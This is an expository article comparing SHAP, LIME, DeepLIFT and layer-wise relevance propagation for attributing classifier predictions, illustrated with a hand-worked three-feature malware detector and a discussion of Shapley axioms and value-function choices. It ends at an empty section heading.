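# SHAP compared with LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining classifier predictions

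## What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input feature of a machine-learning model, that divides the credit for a single prediction among those features. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are four well-known methods for producing such lists. Their inventors published them between 2015 and 2017 and tested them mostly on images, text and DNA sequences. Security researchers have since applied them to software that detects malware and network intrusions.

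Suppose a malware detector flags a program on an office computer, and an analyst must decide whether to quarantine the file. The alert gives no reason for the verdict. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) write in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that an analyst needs to know why the detector flagged this file, whether it relied on malicious behaviour or on an incidental pattern in its training data, and whether the same explanation would hold for similar files. Opaque decisions can lead analysts to trust the software too much or too little, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of tools that sort alerts for analysts.

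### From a file to a score

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a class, here malicious or benign. Its inputs are features, which are measurable properties of the file expressed as numbers. Real detectors use many features. The dataset in *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), built from 3.2 million files, represents each Windows program as a list of 2,568 numbers. These cover byte statistics, the file's headers, matches against 76 strings or string patterns, and details of the digital signature, such as whether a certificate is self-signed.

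The class labels in that dataset come from antivirus products. A file is labeled malicious if five or more unrelated products detect it, and benign if none detects it in a new scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. A classifier trained on these labels learns to reproduce the antivirus verdicts, so an explanation of its output primarily explains how it reproduces them.

Most classifiers compute a score before they reach a decision. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the score can be any real number and that a value above zero means the classifier has detected the class. Often the score is the log-odds, or logit, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class. A log-odds score s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)),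 so a score of 0 means 50 per cent, 2 means about 88 per cent and −2 means about 12 per cent.

Whether an attribution divides up the probability or the score matters, because the probability flattens out near 0 and 1 while the score does not. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) give a simple case in *Not Just A Black Box*, the first paper on DeepLIFT. A model adds two inputs and converts the sum into a probability, which is 0.5 when both inputs are zero. If one input is 100 and the other stays at zero, the active input gets a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets only 0.25, since the probability cannot rise above 1. Measured on the sum before the conversion, an input of 100 contributes 100 in both cases, and Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining this sum. LIME's original description uses the probability instead. Two attributions for the same file can therefore differ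 just because one divides up the score and the other the probability.

### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a dataset. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, cautions that features that matter globally may not matter for a particular input, and vice versa. It connects this distinction to the difference between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it.

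*eDySec* (2026), a system for finding malicious packages in the public repository of Python software, uses both global and local attributions. Its developers first used SHAP over all samples to find the features with the most influence overall, including reading the list of processes and accessing the user's home directory. That summary did not show how the features combined in any one verdict, which an analyst reviewing a single alert needs to know. The developers then plotted attributions for single benign and malicious packages, and ran LIME to check whether the local explanations agreed.

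Attribution is a small part of what people mean by explaining a model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish it from explanations that cite similar examples, state rules, or describe what change to the input would have altered the outcome. They also distinguish it from causal analysis, which concerns what would happen if someone intervened on a feature. Most attribution methods instead measure association relative to a chosen point of comparison, and their results can be read as causal only under assumptions that users rarely state.

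All four methods are also post hoc, meaning they explain a model that has already been trained. The alternative is to build a model that people can understand directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, review both approaches and note that the expected trade-off between accuracy and transparency may not exist in many datasets. However, a security team that buys its detector from a vendor can seldom choose a transparent model instead.

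### The additive form

LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP came out of separate lines of work and looked unrelated until Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, observed that their explanations share one form:

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ z′ᵢ, with i running from 1 to M.

Let f be the classifier's output and x the input to be explained. The explanation model g is a simple approximation of f near x. M is the number of features in the explanation, and z′ is a row of M zeros and ones, where a 1 in position i means that feature i keeps its value from x and a 0 means that it is treated as missing. The attribution of feature i is φᵢ, which is positive if the feature pushes the output up and negative if it pushes it down. The base value φ₀ is the output of g when every feature is missing.

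The function h_x converts each row of zeros and ones back into an input the classifier can process. For a text classifier that counts words, h_x restores a word's original count where z′ᵢ is 1 and sets it to zero where z′ᵢ is 0. The explanation can also use different features from the model. For example, a text classifier may represent each word as a long list of numbers, while the explanation lists the words themselves.

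z′ᵢ = 1 means that the classifier receives the feature's actual value, even if that value is 0. For example, if a file has no digital signature, the feature "signed" has the value 0, and z′ᵢ = 1 means that the classifier receives that 0. The absence of a signature can therefore have its own positive attribution.

When every z′ᵢ is 1, g equals the base value plus the sum of all the attributions, which should at least approximately match f(x). The base value depends on the detector and on the scale of its output. *Explainable and Resilient ML-Based Physical-Layer Attack Detectors* (2025) explains predictions as probabilities and reports a base value of about 0.1, so each explanation starts from about a 10 per cent chance of attack, which each feature then raises or lowers. *NLLog* (2026), a detector of anomalies in computer logs, uses log-odds and has a base value of −14.76, or odds of roughly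 one to 2.6 million. The features must together contribute more than 14.76 before the detector reports an anomaly. A contribution of 0.2 is therefore large for the attack detector but very small for the log detector.

The methods set φ₀ and the φᵢ differently. In LIME, the φᵢ are the weights of a linear model fitted to the classifier's behaviour near x, and their total need not equal f(x). DeepLIFT sets φ₀ to the classifier's output on a single reference input that stands for missing features, and the attributions add up to the difference between f(x) and φ₀. SHAP sets φ₀ to the classifier's average output and calculates the φᵢ with a formula from cooperative game theory, the only one that satisfies a set of conditions called the Shapley axioms.

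Lundberg and Lee fit LRP into the scheme by treating it as DeepLIFT with every reference activation (a neuron's output on the reference input) fixed at zero. Shrikumar and colleagues, whom they cite for this equivalence, wrote only that the two methods give similar results if all reference activations are zero, as happens when the reference input is all zeros and the network has no bias terms (constants added inside its neurons). They added that biases are often not zero in practice.

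The common form consists of one number per feature plus a constant, but it doesn't specify what the numbers should be or what "missing" means. It also has no term for a combined effect, so if two features matter only together, g can only represent their effect as two separate numbers.

### What each method needs from the model

The four methods return the same kind of list, but they are not interchangeable, because only some of them work on any classifier. LIME and Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, are model-agnostic, meaning that they only need to submit inputs and read the outputs. DeepLIFT and LRP are model-specific. They pass credit backward through the model's internal structure, so in practice they need a neural network whose weights are available.

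LRP applies slightly more widely than that. Bach and colleagues require only that the classifier split into layers of computation, and they also applied the method to support vector machines, an older type of classifier, over bag-of-words features. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes the same two uses for text. LRP still needs access to the inner steps of the computation. Not every version of SHAP is model-agnostic. TreeSHAP, a fast variant for models made of decision trees, works directly on the trees.

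| Method | Published | What it needs | What it returns | What it compares the input with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 2015 | The weights of a neural network, or the inner steps of another layered classifier | One relevance value per feature; the values should add up to the score | A score of zero, where the classifier is undecided |
| LIME | 2016 | Queries to the model | The weights of a small linear model that holds near the input | Altered copies of the input with some features switched off |
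| DeepLIFT | 2016, revised 2017 | The weights of a neural network and a reference input | One contribution per feature; together they equal the score minus the reference's score | The reference input |
| Kernel SHAP | 2017 | Queries to the model and background data, a sample of inputs that supplies values for missing features | One number per feature; together they equal the score minus the base value | The average output over the background data |

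The distinction matters for malware because many Windows malware detectors are gradient-boosted trees, large collections of decision trees trained one after another, which DeepLIFT cannot explain. An analyst with such a detector can use LIME, Kernel SHAP or TreeSHAP. *NLLog*, whose classifier is of this type, uses TreeSHAP.

If the detector is a neural network, the choice of method depends on who has access to its weights. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) call methods that only query the model black-box and methods that use its weights white-box. They point out that someone auditing a remote service sees only its outputs, whereas a stand-alone malware detector usually computes both the prediction and the explanation, so the network is available. They see little reason to use a black-box method in the second case, because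 it must approximate the model and can miss information contained in the weights.

The differences in the last column of the table get less attention than the others, but they make explanations diverge just as much. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) advise users to decide what they want to measure differences against before they pick a reference, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the revised account of DeepLIFT. This advice applies equally to SHAP, LIME and LRP, although LRP users don't explicitly choose a reference.

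### A detector with three features

A detector small enough to work out by hand makes the methods easier to compare. The one used from here on is invented, and it describes each file by three yes/no features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- x₁: the file is packed. Packing compresses or encrypts a program, which changes its signature and can hide it from scanners that look for known code, as MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020) explains.
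- x₂: the file writes a start-up key, an entry in the Windows registry that makes a program run whenever the user logs in. Attackers use such entries to keep malware running on a machine, according to MITRE's *Boot or Logon Autostart Execution*, though plenty of ordinary software starts this way too.
- x₃: the file is signed, meaning that it carries a digital signature from its publisher.

The detector's score is

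f = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₁ − x₃.

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a standard component of neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others as they are. The detector flags a file if the score is above zero. The formula amounts to a tiny neural network with one hidden neuron, whose bias is −1, and its weights are in plain view, so all four methods can explain it. With three yes/no features there are only eight possible files:

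| x₁ packed | x₂ start-up key | x₃ signed | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The file to be explained is (1,1,1), meaning that it is packed, writes a start-up key and is signed. The detector gives it a score of 2, or a probability of about 88 per cent if the score is read as log-odds, and flags it. The reference input, (0,0,0), scores 0, so attributions that account for the whole difference between the two scores must add up to 2. If the baseline were instead the average score of all eight files, which is 0.5, the attributions would have to add up to 1.5.

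No additive explanation can reproduce the whole table, because it has only one number, φ₁, for the effect of packing. Packing raises the score by 1 in a file that writes no start-up key and by 3 in a file that does, whether or not the file is signed.

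## What the Shapley value guarantees

When features interact, dividing credit among them is like dividing the earnings of a joint venture, where a partner may add a lot to one group of partners and nothing to another. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for such divisions in 1953, and SHAP applies it to a model's features.

### Averaging over orders of arrival

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number to every subset of players, called a coalition, with v(∅) = 0. The value v(S) is the amount that the members of coalition S can obtain together. *Transversality of the Shapley value* (Moretti and Patrone, 2008) describes the problem as converting this information about groups into a payoff for each player.

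In a prediction, the players are the features. A coalition S is a set of features treated as known, with the rest treated as missing, and the value function v gives each coalition a score. For the detector's verdict on the file (1,1,1), suppose a missing feature takes the value 0, as in the reference input. The coalition of x₁ and x₂ then stands for the file (1,1,0), which scores 3. Because the reference input scores 0, v(S) is the detector's score for the file that S stands for. With a different detector, one might have to subtract the reference input's score first.

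Now let the features arrive one at a time, starting from the all-zero file, and credit each with the change in score that it causes. This change is the feature's marginal contribution. If the order is x₁, x₂, x₃, the score moves from 0 to 1, then to 3, then down to 2, so the credits are 1, 2 and −1. The Shapley value of a feature is its average marginal contribution over all n! possible orders, each counted equally. Three features can arrive in six orders:

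| Order of arrival | x₁ packed | x₂ start-up key | x₃ signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Every row adds up to 2, the difference between the file's score and the reference input's, so the averages also add up to 2. The detector adds 2 points when packing and a start-up key occur together. In each order, the whole bonus goes to whichever of the two comes later. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 1 point from the bonus. Packing also adds 1 point by itself, so its average is 2.

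Many orders lead to the same marginal contribution, since all that matters is which features have already arrived. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The factor |S|! is the number of orders in which they can arrive before feature i, and (n − |S| − 1)! is the number of orders in which the rest can arrive after it. For packing, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other feature and 1/3 for the coalition of both others. Its attribution is therefore 1/3 · 1 + 1/6 · 3 + 1/6 · 1 + 1/3 · 3 = 2, as in the table. The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, so software for real detectors has to estimate this sum or find a faster way to compute it.

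### Four axioms with one solution

Shapley justified using the average over orders, rather than some other average, by arguing that it is the only rule that meets three conditions, or axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* sets them out. Later authors usually split his first axiom in two, and *The Explanation Game* (2019) states the resulting four for use with machine-learning models.

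Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to v(N), the value of the full coalition. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them, which rules out favouring one because of its name or its position in the list.

The null-player axiom, often called the dummy axiom, gives zero to a feature that never changes the value of any coalition. Moretti and Patrone mention a rule that would break it, in which each newcomer shares its marginal contribution with the players who joined earlier, so a player who adds nothing can still receive something. Finally, additivity requires that if a game's values are the sums of the values of two other games with the same players, its attributions must be the sums of theirs. Explaining a detector that adds the scores of two smaller models must therefore give the same result as explaining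 each model separately and adding the attributions.

The proof that only one rule satisfies all four axioms starts with scaled unanimity games, in which a coalition gets a fixed number α if it includes every member of some chosen group and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group never change the payoff, so they get zero by the null-player axiom. The members are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal amounts. By efficiency these amounts add up to α, so each member gets α divided by the size of the group.

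Every game is a sum of such games in exactly one way, so additivity determines its attributions. The multiple for a group S is Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all coalitions T inside S. For packing and the start-up key together, this is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2. The detector's only other nonzero multiples are 1 for packing alone and −1 for the signature alone. Packing and the start-up key split the 2 equally, so packing gets 1 + 1 = 2, the start-up key gets 1, and the signature gets −1. Every rule that satisfies the axioms must give the same attributions, and the average over orders is such a rule.

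### Monotonicity in place of additivity

The economist H. Peyton Young derived the same formula from a different set of axioms. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982), a working paper that led to his 1985 journal article, keeps efficiency and symmetry but replaces the other two axioms with strong monotonicity. This condition requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, its payoff must be at least as large too.

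This excludes, for example, a rule that Moretti and Patrone discuss, which divides the total in proportion to how much is lost when each player leaves the full coalition. The file's score falls by 3 without packing and by 2 without the start-up key, and rises by 1 without the signature, so the rule divides the 2 points into 1.5, 1 and −0.5. If the detector were changed so that a signature lowered the score by 2 instead of 1, packing would still add the same amount to every coalition and its Shapley value would stay at 2, but this rule would reduce its share from 1.5 to 1.

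Young's proof also breaks games into simple parts, and it derives the null-player axiom from symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity instead of assuming it. In a game where every coalition gets zero, all players are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them zero. If a player in any other game has only zero marginal contributions, its contributions match those in the all-zero game, so applying monotonicity in both directions gives that player zero too.

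Next, we write the game as a sum of unanimity games and delete every term that does not involve a given player. The player's marginal contributions stay the same, so its payoff does too. For the start-up key, only the 2-point term it shares with packing remains, and by symmetry the key gets half. For packing, two terms remain, worth 1 and 2 points. The start-up key takes 1 of these 3 points, so by efficiency packing gets the other 2. Young extends the argument to games with any number of terms by induction. He points out that the argument needs only the assumption that a player's payoff depends solely on its own marginal contributions.

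### SHAP's three properties and the missing fourth

Lundberg and Lee applied Young's result to explanations of models. Their theorem uses three properties, including local accuracy and consistency. Local accuracy, another name for efficiency, requires the base value and the attributions to add up to the model's output. Consistency is strong monotonicity applied to models. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's attribution must not fall.

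Missingness requires an attribution of zero for any feature missing from the input being explained. It constrains attributions very little, and not at all for the detector's file, which has no missing features. Missingness is also weaker than the null-player axiom, which requires zero attribution for features that are present but make no difference to the prediction.

According to the theorem, only the Shapley value has all three properties. Young's proof also needs symmetry, which consistency does not imply, although Lundberg and Lee argue in their supplement that it does and call symmetry redundant. A counterexample is the method that always adds features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, as in the first row of the table. Its attributions for the file are (1, 2, −1), which add up to 2, so local accuracy holds. Missing features can be given zero, which satisfies missingness. Consistency holds because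 each attribution is one of the feature's marginal contributions, and it cannot fall if they all rise or stay the same. Yet these attributions differ from the Shapley values, (2, 1, −1).

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) includes a counterexample of this kind in an appendix. The model multiplies three yes/no features, all equal to 1 in the input, so none has any effect without the other two. The Shapley value gives each feature a third of the credit, whereas adding the features in a fixed order gives all the credit to the last one.

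A more extreme rule, which adds 5 to packing's Shapley value and subtracts 5 from the start-up key's whatever the model does, also satisfies the three properties. The file's attributions become (7, −4, −1), which still add up to 2, and because the shift is constant, an attribution still cannot fall when a feature's contributions rise. Yet packing would get 5 even in a detector that ignored it, so the three properties alone do not even guarantee zero credit for a useless feature.

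Van Batenburg (2025) gave the full repair in a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. The thesis traces the error to a step in the supplement where Lundberg and Lee swap two features, which is valid only if symmetry already holds. Simply adding symmetry, however, conflicts with missingness and local accuracy. Suppose two features are each worth 1 alone and 2 together, and the second is missing from the input. Missingness gives the second feature zero, and symmetry then gives the first zero as well, but local accuracy requires the first to receive 1.

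Van Batenburg therefore applies symmetry only to features that are present, and checks the condition for consistency only on coalitions of those features. He turns each model into a cooperative game and uses Young's theorem to prove that exactly one explanation satisfies these two restricted properties together with local accuracy and missingness. He also corrects Lundberg and Lee's printed formula, which gives the coalition that includes a feature the weight meant for the coalition before that feature joined. In one of his examples, the printed formula distributes only 1 of the 2 available points.

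The correction doesn't change the detector's Shapley values, which are still (2, 1, −1). But it invalidates Lundberg and Lee's inference from the theorem that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. A method can satisfy both and violate symmetry instead. SHAP users are therefore assuming that features share a joint effect equally. Anyone with a reason to credit one feature before another, such as knowing which causes which, can reject that assumption and keep the other properties.

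### Whether the axioms suit an explanation

Economists have argued about additivity since the 1950s, and Moretti and Patrone consider it more debatable than Shapley's other conditions. The original complaint was about using the value to arbitrate between people. Suppose players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together in one venture, and players 2 and 3 can earn 1 together in another. Splitting each venture's earnings equally gives player 2 a total of 1 and the others 1/2 each. But if all three negotiate over both ventures at once, players 1 and 3 can threaten to walk out together and leave player 2 with nothing, so they might reasonably demand more.

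This complaint has little force against SHAP because features do not negotiate. Additivity is convenient for malware detectors made of many decision trees, since the attributions for the whole collection are the sums of those for the single trees. This benefit depends on the scale, because trees whose outputs add up to a log-odds score do not add up to a probability. Sundararajan and Najmi defend additivity by arguing that attributions force a model into a linear form, so they should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has.

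Efficiency is harder to defend when features interact. *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique of Shapley values in statistics, asks why feature importances should add up at all in that case. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats the objection and extends it to correlated features. Both works deal with importance over a whole dataset, but the problem also appears in a single prediction. A second detector, with the score 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃, has no interaction. It gives the file (1,1,1) the same score as the first detector, 2, and the same Shapley values from the all-zero reference, (2, 1, −1).

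The two detectors give the same attributions but respond differently when the file's start-up key is removed. In the second detector, the file still scores 1 and triggers an alert. In the original, removing the key also removes the bonus, so the score drops to 0 and the alert disappears. An analyst who saw only the attributions could not tell the detectors apart, and might wrongly expect the original to behave like the second. The key's attribution of 1 in the original is an average of 0 and 2, and the key does not contribute 1 in any of the six orders. *Feature Importance* raises a similar objection about what a Shapley value of 7.2 means.

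Equal sharing can also look odd when features are substitutes. Suppose a detector gives 1 point to a packed file that has either a start-up key or a scheduled task, and a file has all three features. The Shapley value gives packing 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each, although removing either of those two alone would change nothing. Moretti and Patrone work through a game with the same numbers and contrast the result with the core, another solution from game theory, which rules out any division that gives a coalition less than it could earn by itself. The core gives the whole point to the irreplaceable player, which here is packing. An analyst might want the Shapley value, which reflects that either substitute could have been decisive, or the core's division, which matches what happens when one feature is removed from the complete file.

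Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) take the criticism further in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They argue that attempts to fix the mathematical problems introduce further complications, such as a need for causal reasoning, and that Shapley values do not naturally serve the purposes people want explanations for. For the detector, the second criticism seems right if the analyst wants to predict what removing a feature would do. If the analyst wants to divide 2 points of score without favouring either half of an interaction, the axioms describe that goal well.

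### Two stories about credit

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether the Shapley value agrees with people's judgements. They reasoned that a good explanation should match the one given by a person who understands the model. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide credit in two stories, and report that the participants' answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. In the first story, 30 people learned about a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They then divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms of a patient who had both. In the second story, three men answered questions and earned a profit set by the best result among them. The first got five right, the second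 four and the third none, so they made $5, and 52 people divided this money among the men.

The sickness story is a weak test of the Shapley formula because fever and cough play identical roles, so any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry gives each of them 1. The profit story is a stronger test. Starting from zero, the Shapley value gives the men $3, $2 and nothing, whereas a split in proportion to correct answers would give them about $2.78, $2.22 and nothing, and a winner-takes-all rule would give the first man everything. But Lundberg and Lee plot only the most common answer in each group, so readers cannot tell how many participants gave it.

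Participants also knew the complete rule, had only two or three inputs to consider, and were given a task already framed as dividing a total. Their answers are evidence that the Shapley value resembles common ideas of fair division, including the symmetry that the theorem needs, but not that such numbers help an analyst understand an unfamiliar detector. The numbers could even mislead. In the sickness story, each symptom gets +1 and so seems to make the patient sicker, but removing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5.

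### Uniqueness for a fixed game

The proofs above treat each feature as either known or missing. Many features are measurements, such as a file's size, and one can restate the axioms as conditions on the model's function over all possible values. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods then satisfy efficiency, symmetry, the dummy axiom and linearity. One is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. For a model that cubes the sum of two inputs, with values of 5 and 1 and a reference of zero for both, the Shapley values are 170 and 46, and the Integrated Gradients attributions are 180 and 36.

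Choosing between the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients requires further axioms. Both methods give the same attributions whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Sundararajan and Najmi single out the Shapley value with one reference input by adding the requirement that raising a feature must not lower its attribution if the model's output never falls as that feature rises. They single out Integrated Gradients by requiring instead that attributions be proportional to the inputs whenever the model depends only on their sum and the reference is zero, as with the attributions of 180 and 36.

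Even for yes/no features, the theorem applies only after someone has decided what the model's score is when a feature is missing. Lundberg and Lee state that the explanation is unique for a given way of turning coalitions into inputs. Researchers have used many such ways, each defining a different game, with very different results. The axioms still fix the attributions in each game, so Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". But the axioms don't help in choosing the game, which Sarpong and Commey describe as often the most consequential decision in the whole procedure.

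The same condition applies to the null-player axiom, which denies credit to features that never matter in the game, because the game may differ from the model. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* considers a game that scores each set of features by how well it predicts the outcome. In that game, a feature is guaranteed zero credit only if it is independent of both the outcome and every other feature, so an irrelevant feature can earn credit through its correlation with a relevant one. In the malware example, the axioms give (2, 1, −1) because missing features were set to zero. They would give a different list if missing features took their values from all eight possible files.

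## Choosing what it means to leave a feature out

Anyone who computes SHAP values must decide which features count as players, which of the model's outputs to explain, and what score a coalition of players gets when the other features are missing. Covert (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, classifies 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, by how they remove features, what model behaviour they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence. The Shapley axioms determine only how to summarise each feature's influence.

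### Four value functions

Let x_S be the file's values for the features in a coalition S, and let T be the set of all other features. Researchers have used four main rules for the score v(S):

| Version | v(S) | What happens to the missing features |
|---|---|---|
| Reference input | f(x_S, r_T) | They take their values from a single reference input r |
| Interventional | E[f(x_S, X_T)] | They take values from the background data, without regard to the known features |
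| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | They take values that are likely given the known features |
| Retraining | f_S(x_S) | A new model, trained on the features in S alone, never receives them |

E stands for an average over the background data, such as files from the detector's training set. If the empty coalition's score is not zero, it becomes the base value. Subtracting the base value from every coalition's score leaves the marginal contributions unchanged.

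To leave out a packed file's start-up key, interventional SHAP averages the model's output over key values from all background files, while conditional SHAP uses values from packed files only. If packing and start-up keys are unrelated, the two averages are the same. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two versions agree when features are independent, so the dispute over which to use concerns correlated features.

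Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, but conditional averages are hard to estimate, so Kernel SHAP draws missing values as if the features were independent. Kumar and colleagues compared each method's definition with what its algorithm computes and classed Kernel SHAP as interventional. When features are correlated, Kernel SHAP's values therefore do not match the formula in the original paper.

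Retraining needs a separate model for every coalition, and all but one of these differ from the model being explained. Even so, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that retraining is closely related to conditional SHAP. If a model's probabilities match the true frequencies in the data, averaging them over the likely values of the missing features gives the probability of the class given the known features alone. A good retrained model would predict the same probability. Frye and colleagues checked this on a survey of drug use, using ten yes/no features about other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD. They trained 1,024 random forests, one per coalition, and the resulting attributions over the whole dataset agreed with conditional SHAP for a single forest. The argument works for probabilities but not for log-odds, because the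 average of the log-odds is not the log-odds of the average probability.

### One file, several answers

Suppose half the files in the background data are packed and write a start-up key, and the other half do neither. Half the files are signed, independently of the other two features. Only four kinds of file occur, each equally often, and their average score is 1. The file (1,1,1) scores 2, so its attributions must now add up to 1.

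Interventional SHAP equals the average of the attributions from using each background file in turn as the reference input:

| Background file | Its score | x₁ packed | x₂ start-up key | x₃ signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| (0,0,1) | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1,0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (1,1,1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Under conditional SHAP, learning that the file is packed also reveals that it writes a start-up key. Such files score 2.5 on average, so whichever of the two features is added first raises the score from 1 to 2.5, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.75. The signature lowers the score by 1, but half the background files already have one, so its average effect is −0.5. The attributions are therefore (0.75, 0.75, −0.5).

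The interventional result gives packing more credit because the detector adds a point for packing alone. To measure that effect, interventional SHAP has to score packed files without a start-up key. It also scores files with a key but no packing. The background data contains neither kind of file. In four of the eight coalitions, half the files it scores don't occur in the data.

These nonexistent files can change the attributions. A detector with the score 3x₂ − x₃ ignores packing, but it gives all four kinds of real file the same scores as the original. Conditional SHAP gives it the same attributions as before, (0.75, 0.75, −0.5). Interventional SHAP gives (0, 1.5, −0.5), which attributes nothing to packing. An analyst who wants to know what the detector's code uses will prefer the interventional attributions, while someone who wants to know which properties of real files go with high scores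 may prefer the conditional ones.

The choice of background data matters as well:

| Rule for missing features | Base value | x₁ packed | x₂ start-up key | x₃ signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Interventional, whole background files | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Interventional, each feature drawn separately | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Interventional, unflagged background files only | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
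| Conditional, all background files | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

Drawing each feature's value separately breaks the link between packing and the start-up key, even when both are left out. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that some earlier work did this, and that it changes even the total credit to be divided among the features. Restricting the background to unflagged files doubles the credit for packing and the key, because none of those files is packed or has the key.

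Each row answers a different question. Kumar and colleagues draw on social science research which found that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen. SHAP values explain why the score is f(x) rather than the base value, but the base value may not be a score anyone would expect. In the example, the average is 1, yet no background file scores 1. With unflagged files as the background, the attributions explain why this file scored higher than those files, which is probably closer to what an analyst wants to know.

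### The case for interventions

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that what Kernel SHAP uses as an approximation is the right definition. They distinguish an object's real properties from the numbers entered into the model. The entered numbers cause the output, however the real properties affect one another, and attribution concerns the effect of those numbers.

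Observing one entry also changes what one expects of the others. Packing may be correlated with start-up keys because malware authors use both, so the average score of packed files partly reflects the keys. Isolating the effect of the packing entry requires setting it to 1 without changing the distribution of the other entries. This is an intervention, written do(x₁ = 1) in causal inference, and the resulting average is the interventional value function.

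Janzing and colleagues illustrate conditional SHAP with a model that returns its first input and ignores its second. If the two inputs are always equal, conditional SHAP divides the credit equally between them. The null-player axiom allows this because the second input carries information in the conditional game.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of the ten measurements recorded for each of 442 patients, yet conditional SHAP gave credit to the other seven. They also give an example in which the attribution moves in the wrong direction. The model is 100x + y, and the data contain equal numbers of the points (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). With x at 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, but the conditional attribution of y falls from about +16 to about −8. This happens because x is always 1 in the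 data when y is 0, so a y of 0 gets part of the credit for x being 1.

Rare values cause a further problem if a conditional average is estimated using only the background inputs that match the known features exactly. If every value in the input is unique, no other input matches any of them. Whichever feature is added first then accounts for the whole difference from the average, so averaging over all orders gives every feature equal credit, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi produced this result for the diabetes model by adding a tiny amount of noise to the data. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a value must be to count.

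They prefer a single reference input, partly because the user can choose one that suits the purpose. For a rejected loan applicant, the reference could be the same age as the applicant and differ only in things that the applicant can change. Age would then receive zero attribution. When there is no obvious reference, they suggest averaging the attributions over many references, which is interventional SHAP.

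### The case for respecting dependence

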